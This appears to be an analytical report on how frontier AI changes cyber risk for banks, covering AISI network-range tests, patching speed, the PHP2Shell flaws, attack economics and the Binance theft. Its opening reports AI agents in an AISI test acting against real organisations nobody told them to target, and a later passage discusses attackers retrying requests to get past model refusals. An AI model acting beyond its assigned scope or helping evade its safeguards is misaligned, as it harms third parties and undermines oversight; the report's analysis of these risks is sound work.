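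Some of the clearest evidence that models can act alone against real organisations came from accidents. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run one security challenge 122 times, with several models and open internet access. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) acted against real people and organisations that nobody had told it to target. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests over the summer. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Many real networks are evidently as weak as the ones AISI imitated in April.

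There is still no publicly confirmed case of attackers using a model as capable as Astra against many hardened targets at once, the combination that would worry a large bank most. The Astra models did original security research on a hardened network, but in a laboratory. The attacks that the NCSC described in November were numerous but used ordinary techniques.

### Whether a monitored bank is safer

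A large bank's head of security could fairly object that AISI tested models on networks that no one was defending. The bank has staff who watch for alerts day and night and can disconnect a suspicious machine. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than fifteen hours to take over Zero Energy, which would give those staff a long time to notice it. The NCSC's experience supports the objection. It finds current attack programs noisy and easy to detect, and thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. AISI's own accident is also mildly encouraging, because its staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, although the agents had already acted by then.

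Part of the objection does not apply to Zero Energy, where automatic protection was running and the models still got through. The April range had no defensive tools. The noise may also be less of a weakness than it looks. AISI did not penalise the models for setting off alarms in April, so their behaviour does not show how quiet they could be if an attacker asked them to be. The NCSC itself warns that future programs may put stealth first.

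Scale also makes the defenders' job harder. Suppose banks' security teams stop 99 of every 100 serious attempts. If attackers make 300 independent attempts across the sector, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because copies of one program behave alike and a bank that catches one can warn the others. The FBI has tried to help with this by publishing 102 internet addresses and other traces connected with ARTEX (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The probability would therefore be lower than 95% for a single well-known program, and closer to 95% if attackers varied their tools.

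Security teams have limited hours, as attackers once did. If alerts multiply, staff cannot investigate them all, and the bank has to let software make some of the decisions. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that a defending program's mistake might disconnect a bank's payment system on payday, while an attacking program that makes a mistake wastes a few dollars and tries again.

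The objection is a good one for a single attack on a large, well-staffed bank, but weaker for a small bank with few security staff or a supplier that no financial regulator supervises. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with real-time incident response, but Zero Energy did not include such a response. Without such a test, nobody can say whether a good security team would stop a model like GPT-6.2 Astra nearly every time or only half the time.

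## How AI changes the speed of attacks and of patching

A bank can also stop an attack if it patches the underlying flaw in time. Bailey says that, with AI, attackers may more often exploit a flaw before it is patched. He also worries that banks and their suppliers could damage their own systems by rushing to keep up.

### The exposure window

*Time to exploit* is the time between a vulnerability becoming public and its first known use in an attack. A firm's *patching time* runs from the same starting day until the firm has installed the patch on its last affected machine. The difference between them is the firm's *exposure window*, the period in which attackers have a working method and the firm still has the flaw:

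exposure window = patching time − time to exploit

If a bank takes 30 days to patch a flaw and attackers need 20 days to produce an exploit, the bank is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets attackers produce the exploit in one day, the bank is exposed for 29 days. To get back to 10, it would have to patch within 11 days, about a third of the time it took before.

Time to exploit is negative when attackers use a flaw before it becomes public. If they start seven days early, a bank that patches 30 days after disclosure is exposed for 37 days, and even a bank that patches within hours is exposed for about seven. Faster patching cannot remove those seven days, so the bank needs some other protection, such as staff who notice the intruder.

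Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw. Tim Glenewinkel of the consultancy PPI and Jonas Schwade of the cyber-rating company Cysmo write in *Neun Tage Blindflug* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) that attackers can now derive exploits from patches faster. This matters most for banks that patch slowly, because their systems still contain the flaw after the patch has revealed it.

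AI could also speed up patching, but not every improvement would help the bank. Researchers usually report a flaw privately, and the software's maintainers release a patch on the day they make the flaw public. If a model writes the patch in an hour instead of a week, the flaw stays secret for less time and is less likely to leak, but the bank still has to find its affected machines, test the patch and install it. The bank would have to speed up those steps to shorten the time it is exposed after the flaw becomes public.

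### How fast attackers already were

The most widely quoted figure is an average time to exploit of minus seven days, from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report by Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026).

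The average of minus seven days can only include flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never use most published flaws. It therefore does not mean that attackers exploit the typical flaw a week before anyone else hears of it. The figures in Google Cloud's report also come from targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated, so they probably over-represent capable attackers and victims who could pay for an investigation.

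An average can also combine two very different groups of flaws. If attackers exploit half of the flaws 30 days before a patch is released and the other half 16 days after, the average is minus seven days, yet fast patching would still protect a bank completely against the second half. Even when some attackers exploit a flaw before the patch, patching promptly can keep out later ones. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, as Help Net Security reports, and at least three more did afterwards.

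AI can explain only a small part of the fall since 2018. Mandiant's data end in December 2025, just over three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Attackers used AI in 2025, for instance in malicious programs that queried a model while running. But The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* notes that most breaches still began with common security gaps. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, at 32%. Patching would not have prevented the many other intrusions that began with deception, such as phone calls that tricked staff.

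The figures support Bailey's concern about speed but don't show that AI is the cause. The average is probably a poor measure of AI's effect from now on, because it is already below zero and a better model cannot make attackers exploit a flaw before they find it. AI may have a larger effect on how many flaws attackers develop exploits for, and on how many groups have an exploit in the first days after a patch.

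### More flaws to fix

The evidence that AI has increased the number of patches is stronger. On 1 September Martin reported an increase in the number of patches issued by companies such as Microsoft. Daly (2026) reports in *AI Vulnerability Surge Forces PHP Outages, Business Delays* that by late October, AI-driven discoveries of software flaws were overwhelming the people who maintain free software and those who run the CVE catalogue, which assigns numbers to publicly known flaws.

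The number of patches can rise without the danger rising, because the flaws were there before anyone found them and each patch that firms install removes one. Microsoft would also release more patches if it searched its own code harder. Martin noted that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws, which is what one would expect if defenders had found most of them first.

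However, the extra patches create more work. The NCSC warned of a wave of patches, and of greater operational risks for organisations that fail to keep up with the faster cycle. A bank that used to fix 50 serious flaws a month and now has to fix 200 will take longer to fix each one unless it adds staff or automates some of the work. So its exposure window can grow even if attackers get no faster.

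Good figures on patching time are scarce, and banks do not usually publish theirs. The technology site Claw Times reports that companies in general take an average of 74 days to fix a serious known flaw. That figure originated with the security company Edgescan in 2025 and reached the site through another outlet. Banks could be faster, because supervisors push them, or slower, because many run old systems that are hard to change. The site also reports that large companies never fix 45% of the flaws in their systems.

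The 74-day average covers serious flaws in general, most of which attackers ignore, while Mandiant's figure of minus seven days covers only flaws that attackers used. Companies may well patch those flaws much faster, so the 81-day gap between the two figures does not show how long the typical company is open to attack. The window for a typical bank is not publicly known.

### The danger of hurried patching

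Muncaster reports that Bailey's second worry is that more frequent patching will cause "operational and resilience challenges" if firms' change, testing and recovery processes cannot adapt. A bank's change process sets out who may alter a system and when. Testers then try the patch on a copy of the system to see whether payments still go through. The recovery process is the plan for undoing the change if it still goes wrong.

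Suppose 1% of a bank's urgent changes cause an outage. With 50 urgent changes a month, the bank should expect one outage every two months. With 200, it should expect two a month, and the chance of a month with no outage falls from about 61% to 13%. To get back to one outage every two months, the bank would have to test well enough to cut its failure rate to 0.25%, while under pressure to test faster. If haste raises the failure rate to 2% instead, the bank should expect four outages a month.

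The outage that began on 19 July 2024 is the best-known case of an update doing this kind of damage. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty file of new rules for detecting attacks. The file made CrowdStrike's program read memory it should not have, and because the program runs deep inside Windows, this crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and some banks interrupted services.

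Speed was part of the cause. Detection rules are useful only if they arrive soon after a new threat appears, so CrowdStrike sent them to all its customers at once, without testing them on a small group first. A bug in the automatic check it relied on let the bad file through. The company later began releasing such files in stages.

The case only partly fits Bailey's worry. The file was not a patch for a vulnerability and did not involve AI. Customers had no chance to test it, so better testing at the banks would not have helped. But the case was worse than the worked example in one respect, because a shared supplier's mistake disrupts many firms on the same morning, while the example treats each bank's outages as separate events.

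### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP were a test case for both of Bailey's worries. PHP is a free programming language that runs on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on such a server without logging in.

Researchers reported several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise reports that a small team of maintainers knew. In 2026, when the flaws were more than a decade old, the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits.

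Calif had worked with OpenAI and with Wiz, a security company owned by Google's parent. According to Claims Journal's *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (2026), Wiz said that a single researcher using frontier models had done in a week what would once have taken "a world-class team months of work". Wiz was estimating its own work, but the claim is believable because human experts had looked at these bugs and set them aside. Other software projects presumably have similar bugs that somebody once judged harmless. Those judgements may need rechecking, which would add more patches.

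The PHP developers had planned to release the patches later, but brought the release forward to Wednesday 21 October after technical details leaked. Amazon's sensors had recorded the first attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, so the time to exploit, by the usual definition, was minus four days. AI had little to do with this, because the attackers seem to have benefited from the leak, which could have happened just as easily in 2018.

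Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. One researcher told CNBC that his team had built an exploit in less than a day, but an exploit that works in a laboratory may not work on most of the world's servers.

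The first well-documented successful attacks came on Saturday 24 October, against decoy servers that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had set up. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded 35 commands started by the web server, and network data showing how the attackers had got in. The researcher warned that he had configured the decoys in a way that made the attack easier. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on Monday 26 October and gave federal civilian agencies until Thursday to fix them.

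The time to exploit was about plus three days when measured to the first successful attack instead of the first attempt. A bank that took eight days to patch was exposed for 12 days counting from the first attempt, and for five counting from the first successful attack. Mandiant's figures are based on attacks it investigated after a break-in, so they are closer to a count from the first successful attack. A headline based on first attempts would therefore make PHP2Shell look worse by comparison than it was.

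By 26 October no one had reported mass exploitation. One research laboratory's decoys and sensors had received more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses, with the busiest hour so far that morning, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws. The head of threat intelligence at watchTowr, another security company, was firm that attackers did not have a reliable exploit that worked indiscriminately.

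Fast patching probably prevented some attacks, but the difficulty of exploiting the flaw seems to have mattered more. Attackers had plenty of targets. Palo Alto Networks had counted more than 22.6 million exposed instances, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had an exploit that worked against standard configurations, and kept it private. If criminals had obtained an equally good exploit in the first week, the outcome could have been much worse.

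### What happened after 26 October

Confirmed attacks remained few, but some were serious. On 29 October, Greig (2026) wrote in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Dream, an Israeli security company, described a much more careful campaign by an attacker it believed to be Chinese. The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls (devices that filter a network's traffic), narrowed them to 240 targets, and broke into 24. Two of those 24 appeared to belong to an organisation connected with the US government.

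Most of the break-ins in Dream's account took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch. The attacker had an exploit tailored to one make of firewall and needed a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control. Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, though Greig does not say how much of the work they did. CISA declined to comment. If Dream is right, a capable group with a short list of targets could attack at the speed Bailey fears, while criminals who wanted to attack everyone were still struggling.

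Firms also had to patch again. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw could let attackers run commands by a related route. In early December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. Jones (2026) noted in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the security community had already come under scrutiny in October because the attacks it predicted were slow to appear.

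For banks, the most visible damage came from the response to the flaws. In Japan, Mizuho's banking and securities businesses halted services, Shizuoka Bank suspended its website and app, and companies in the Mitsubishi UFJ group stopped some online services. More than 30 British government services were still offline the day after the patches came out. Taking a service offline closes the exposure window immediately, but it also cuts off customers. Deliberate shutdowns like these are easier to explain and reverse than a crash. Still, several Japanese banks interrupted services in the same week because of flaws that no attacker is reported to have used against them.

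The attacks did not come, but that alone does not make the shutdowns an overreaction. On 21 October the banks knew that the flaws were severe, that details had leaked and that somebody was already trying to use them, but not how hard the exploit would be to use.

### Choosing what to patch first

Bailey asks firms and their technology suppliers to strengthen vulnerability management, which means keeping track of the software they run, learning of its flaws, and deciding which to fix first. Glenewinkel and Schwade write that in many IT departments the response to PHP2Shell stalled on the question of where PHP was running at all, because internal inventories often missed systems at the edges of the network.

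The two men's firms examined the 50 largest banks and 50 largest insurers in the German market from the outside on 29 October. They found more than 12,000 servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Each institution had between 10 and more than 2,500 of them. The firms relied on the version details that servers send when someone connects. These can make a patched server look unpatched if its supplier has added the fix to an older version. Both firms also have a commercial interest in the subject. But a bank with 2,500 such servers and an incomplete inventory cannot be sure that it has patched them all.

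Firms also have to decide what to fix first, and they often use two scores for that. One rates how severe a flaw would be if somebody exploited it, and PHP2Shell scored 9.2 out of 10. The other, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. It was roughly 5 to 12% in the first days, when attackers were already trying to exploit PHP2Shell, and reached 99.98% only around 26 October. A bank that waited for EPSS to rise that high, or for CISA's confirmation, would have started patching five days after the patch came out.

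Yet a bank cannot treat every flaw as an emergency. Suppose that 1% of patches cause an outage after full testing and 3% do after hurried testing. A bank that hurries all 200 patches in a month should expect six outages, compared with 2.2 if it hurries only the ten that fix the most dangerous flaws and tests the rest fully. If a break-in would cost 20 times as much as an outage, hurrying a patch is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during the days saved is above 0.1%. A flaw like PHP2Shell easily exceeds that threshold, but most flaws probably fall below it, since attackers never use them.

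Smaller firms have less room to make such choices. In *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), a consultant at the security company GuidePoint said that very large organisations were patching immediately, and that small and medium-sized ones without the budget would suffer most. Even a rich bank depends on its suppliers. Cisco and Oracle both sell products that contain PHP. Five days after the patch, Oracle was still adding to its list of affected products, and Cisco was still investigating whether several of its own were vulnerable.

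## How AI changes the cost of attacks

Bailey thinks frontier models may also change a third feature of cyber risk, its "economics". He does not explain the word in the published passages, although The Next Web took his argument to be mainly about economics. The most natural meaning is that attacks may become cheaper. Cheaper attacks could threaten firms that have escaped so far mainly because nobody could earn enough by attacking them.

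### When an attack pays

A criminal who attacks for money can expect a profit if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *V* is the gain if it does, and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose *p* is 2%. If an attempt costs $20,000, only targets worth more than $1 million pay. If the cost falls to $500, any target worth more than $25,000 pays.

The fall in cost is unlikely to change whether criminals attack the richest targets. For a target worth $10 million, it raises the expected profit from $180,000 to $199,500. But for a target worth $500,000, it turns an expected loss of $10,000 into a profit of $9,500. Many small banks and their suppliers could be in that position. A payroll software company with 80 small banks as customers may have almost nothing worth stealing in its own accounts. But if its access to each bank is worth $2,000 to a criminal, the company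 is a target worth $160,000, and attacking it has become profitable.

Criminals won't necessarily attack every profitable target. A specialist who has time for one attack a month will choose the richest target available, however cheap the others have become to attack. Cheaper attacks therefore put smaller firms in more danger if attackers can also run many at once.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which models attackers and defenders who adapt to each other, rearranges the same condition to give the share of attacks that defenders must block. Attacks become unprofitable once that share exceeds 1 − *c*/*V*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *V* is the value of the target. For a target worth $1 million, cutting the cost of an attempt from $20,000 to $500 raises the threshold from 98% to 99.95%, so defenders can let through only one attack in 2,000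 instead of one in 50.

The condition does not apply to a government that wants to shut down a rival's payment system, or to a saboteur with a grudge. They may be willing to lose money on every attack, but they still have budgets. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent. At $20,000 per attempt, a saboteur with $100,000 could make five attempts and would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. At $500 per attempt, the same money buys 200 attempts and a 98% chance. Cheaper sabotage may matter more for financial stability than cheaper theft, because a thief usually needs the payment system to keep working to collect the money.

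### What an AI attack costs to run

The best-known figure is the median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range. The fastest run cost an estimated $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

In the spring, it was unclear whether AI was cheaper than a human expert, even where it might be more skilled. British financial authorities warned in May that models might exceed skilled practitioners in some areas, according to dig.watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview cost about $2,900 to $3,500 for each success on The Last Ones, the easier range, because seven of its ten attempts failed. A human expert would cost $1,750 to $2,625, assuming the job takes 14 hours. AISI estimates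 that a human would need about 20 hours, which would raise the human's cost to between $2,500 and $3,750, roughly the same as the model's.

By December, the costs were no longer close. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so there were no failed attempts to pay for. Its median cost of $168 was around a twentieth of Bowley's estimate for Mythos Preview, even though Astra faced a much harder network. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different methods, but at the hourly rates Bowley used, $168 would pay a human expert for about an hour.

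Models that anyone can download are even cheaper, but less capable. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models, using the developers' advertised prices. The table compares the costs of the paper's runs on the ranges with those of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Range | Cost of a run | Result |
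|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 (median) | Full control in all 12 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | About $85 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | About $46 | Stalled after step 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | $1.19 | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model |

A run that costs $1.19 but gets stuck is of little use to an attacker who needs the whole attack to work. Low prices matter more on shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much, on tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. An attacker could save money by using a cheap model for the routine steps and paying for a better one only for the hard steps.

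Frontier models can also do some difficult technical work cheaply. In one AISI challenge, GPT-5.5 built a disassembler, a tool that turns a program's machine code into readable instructions, and used it to decode another program. This took under eleven minutes and cost $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

The downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, attackers could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines by mid-2027. The institute cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

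### Costs that the price of a run leaves out

AISI's $168 covers only the computing for the middle stages of an intrusion. A criminal first has to find a suitable target and get into its network, and afterwards has to turn control of the network into money and avoid prison.

Attackers also need access to a model that will help them. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries to get one answer from Astra and between two and three from Sol. An intrusion takes many requests, and OpenAI applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky, so the attacker might lose the account long before completing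 the intrusion. Attackers who use open models avoid most of these obstacles. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers asked again.

The gain is also smaller than the amount stolen. Launderers take a share, and companies or police may freeze the money first. So a more realistic condition is

*p* × *k* × *V* > *c* + *s*

where *k* is the share the attacker keeps and *s* is every other cost of an attempt, including the risk of arrest. Suppose *p* is still 2%, *k* is one half and *s* is $5,000. When a run costs $20,000, a target has to be worth $2.5 million. When it costs $500, the target has to be worth $550,000. The price of a run has fallen by a factor of 40, but the smallest profitable target has shrunk by a factor of only about 4.5. Even free computing would bring the threshold down no further than $500,000.

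*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models the security of future mobile networks as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, but its model of the attacker is general. The attacker's profit is the return on the attack minus a fixed cost of developing it and the expected cost of being identified. If AI halves the cost of effort, the return before those two deductions doubles. With deductions of $140,000, a gang would not attack for a return of $100,000 but would for $200,000. AI can therefore bring in new attackers even if the risk of arrest stays the same, and governments can deter some of them by raising that risk.

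### Whether defenders save as much

Defenders can buy the same computing power as attackers at the same price, and they have several advantages in using it. A bank testing its own systems can give the model source code and passwords, and it doesn't need to launder stolen money or avoid detection. Once the maintainers of a shared library fix a flaw, every firm that installs the update is protected from it, while an attacker has to pay for each new target separately. Defenders have also had access to the best models first, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

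The usual reply is that a defender has to fix every system because an attacker needs only one opening. Suppose a bank has 500 systems, each with a 1% chance of having an opening an attacker could use. The chance that at least one does is above 99%. If AI helps the bank cut the chance for each system to 0.1%, the chance for the whole bank is still 39%. Lowering that to about 5% requires cutting the chance for each system to 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement on the original 1%.

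This is a good argument about breaking into a network, but a weaker one about what the attacker does next. An attacker inside a network has to take many steps, and the defenders may need to notice only one. If an intrusion takes eight steps and each has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the attacker completes all eight unnoticed about 17% of the time. AISI's tests had no defenders watching, so its cost figures are little help in estimating the cost of an attack that has to avoid detection.

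*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a precise version of the optimistic view. In its model, a defender and an attacker search for the same vulnerability, and the attacker gains by finding it first. The attacker gives up altogether once the defender's discovery rate times its repair rate reaches a threshold. That threshold is the target's value times the attacker's search productivity, divided by the attacker's cost.

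If the attacker's cost falls to a fortieth, the threshold becomes 40 times higher. Defenders could meet it by both finding and repairing flaws about 6.3 times faster, since 6.3 × 6.3 is roughly 40. If repair gets no faster, they have to find flaws 40 times faster. AI has sped up the finding of flaws far more than the testing and installing of patches, so the threshold is hard to meet at the moment, and it gets harder still if AI also makes attackers more productive. For defenders who fall short, the paper finds that a better defence may at first make attackers try harder but never raises the probability of a compromise.

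*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that defensive spending can encourage attackers to spend as well. Its attackers use AI both to strengthen the attack itself and to weaken the defender's AI. The second use gains them more when the defender has invested more, because there is more defence to weaken. The two papers treat defence differently, so they don't really conflict. Repairing a flaw removes it, but a system that detects suspicious behaviour can become less useful as attackers learn to avoid it. If both papers are right, removing flaws is the safer use of a bank's money.

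Defenders can also try to raise the attacker's costs directly. *Security Without Detection* (2025) studies doing this for small connected devices by making attackers use computing power and time. In its calculations, an attack costs the attacker between $1.10 and $312, while the defender's cost stays near half a cent. Even under pessimistic assumptions, the attacker pays over 100 times as much as the defender. But this is enough to deter only attackers who value the target at less than $10,000, and most banks are worth more than that. The ratio also depends on the value of the attacker's time. It falls to about 640 to 1 if an hour is worth $1, and an hour of waiting adds very little to the cost of an automated attack.

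Better defences may also change which attackers remain. In the model of mobile networks, stronger security on known routes of attack drives out ordinary criminals but increases what a highly capable attacker gains by inventing a new route. AI can also make new routes cheaper to invent. A bank could then face fewer attacks but still be exposed to a more dangerous one.

On balance, cheap AI probably helps defenders if they can fix security flaws quickly and helps attackers otherwise. A large bank with a good IT inventory and its own test systems may benefit overall. A small supplier with two administrators may not, and the bank may depend on that supplier.

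### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejected the claim. The theft is an obvious first case to examine for proof that AI has changed the economics of attacks.

The hackers who attacked Binance prepared for months, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), which draws on Binance's own report. In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and move its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident said the hackers had advertised the tool so that it appeared above the genuine version in search results. Binance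 noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the login details, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.

In September a second engineer, who was looking for another job, interviewed with a company that did not exist, met its supposed chief executive by video, and then downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later they started the theft, using one of these computers and login details stolen from the other developer. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes and were still taking other coins nearly four hours after they began.

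Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused login details, and says, "None of it required a model." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, drawing the opposite conclusion: "AI is just making hacking so much easier now." Both men have an interest in how the hack is explained. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, and a founder may prefer to blame a new technology rather than the exchange's own controls.

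The public evidence favours Segal. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the theft, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence of this, because an ordinary script can empty a wallet in minutes. Several experts suspected that North Korean hackers use models to research targets and deceive employees, though Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, notes that this is unconfirmed. The laundering is also weak evidence of AI use. The analysis company Elliptic traced the money through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions but found no evidence that AI agents had made the decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

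Segal's argument leaves open the possibility that a step that did not require a model was still cheaper with one, and the published accounts cannot rule that out. But a theft on this scale made financial sense long before AI reduced anyone's costs, so cost can hardly have decided whether this one was worth attempting. If 50 people worked on it for five months, at $200,000 a year each, it would have cost about $4.2 million. Other companies froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds, leaving around $3.45 billion, and the launderers might take half of that. The attack would then be profitable on average if its chance of success was above roughly 0.25%. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each had been a full attempt, one success in 58 would be a rate of 1.7%, about seven times what the hackers needed.

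The price of a run leaves out the difficulty of keeping and laundering the stolen money, which the thieves faced later. TraderTraitor usually hands its loot straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, a researcher at the security company DTEX told Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*. The US Justice Department obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money. The theft took only an evening, but more than three weeks later $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

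Cryptocurrency losses do not yet seem to come from many cheap attacks on small targets either. Zhao puts the number of hacks at three or four a day (Ingham, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, 2026). Yet North Korean hackers accounted for 89% of reported losses in 2026, according to data from the analysis company Chainalysis cited in EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026). Most of the money is going to one state-backed attacker that can pay skilled people to work patiently and has little reason to fear arrest.

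The hackers who attacked Binance used an AI tool that the company had already connected to its own systems, so they did not have to buy or build one. This may be the part of the attack most relevant to banks. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models how much a firm should spend on protecting the AI it uses. When the AI's capability and the loss from a breach are together small enough, the most profitable amount is zero. Above that point, the amount grows in proportion to how widely the firm uses AI, and rises with capability and potential loss. A firm that gives its staff a more powerful assistant without increasing its security budget may therefore be making itself cheaper to attack.

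Deceiving the engineers was the slowest part of the Binance operation, and AI could make this kind of work cheaper too. In a separate North Korean campaign that the FBI calls FaceStealer, hackers stole more than $400 million over 18 months by luring people into fake video meetings. They mostly replayed webcam recordings of earlier victims, which needs no AI, but in some cases they used AI to imitate well-known people in the industry. Posing as the head of an invented company on a video call takes hours of a skilled person's time, so it is worthwhile only when the target has access to a great deal of money. If software could do it convincingly for a few dollars, it would be worth targeting people with access to less, such as a payments clerk at a small bank.

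## How a cyberattack could become a financial crisis

The Binance theft cost more than $6 billion, but ordinary banks kept taking deposits and making payments. A cyberattack becomes *systemic* only when it stops the financial system from providing something the economy needs and cannot quickly get elsewhere. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* lists these essential services, including payments, clearing and settlement, deposits and credit, insurance, and trading in the shares, bonds and derivatives that companies use to raise money and limit their risks.

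The kind of damage also matters. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) uses a standard division of attacks into those on confidentiality, availability and integrity. If attackers steal customer records (confidentiality), the bank may have to pay compensation but can keep working. If they shut down its systems (availability), it cannot pay anyone until it restores them. If they alter or destroy its records (integrity), the bank may be unable to restart safely even when its machines work, because it no longer knows who owns what.

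### From a disabled bank to hoarded cash

Banks keep money, called reserves, in accounts at the central bank and use it to pay each other. Suppose Bank A normally sends Bank B $10 billion a day and receives about the same in return. Then an attack locks A out of its payment systems, so it cannot send anything. B's payments still arrive in A's account, because a transfer needs only the sender's instruction. By evening B is $10 billion short, and A has money it cannot pass on. Eisenbach and colleagues call a bank in A's position a "liquidity black hole".

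The three economists, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated how far such a shortage would spread. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, the system through which US banks make large payments. For each day, they deleted the outgoing payments of one of the five most active banks, kept all other banks' payments unchanged, and calculated the reserves each bank would have had at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day unusually low, more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days.

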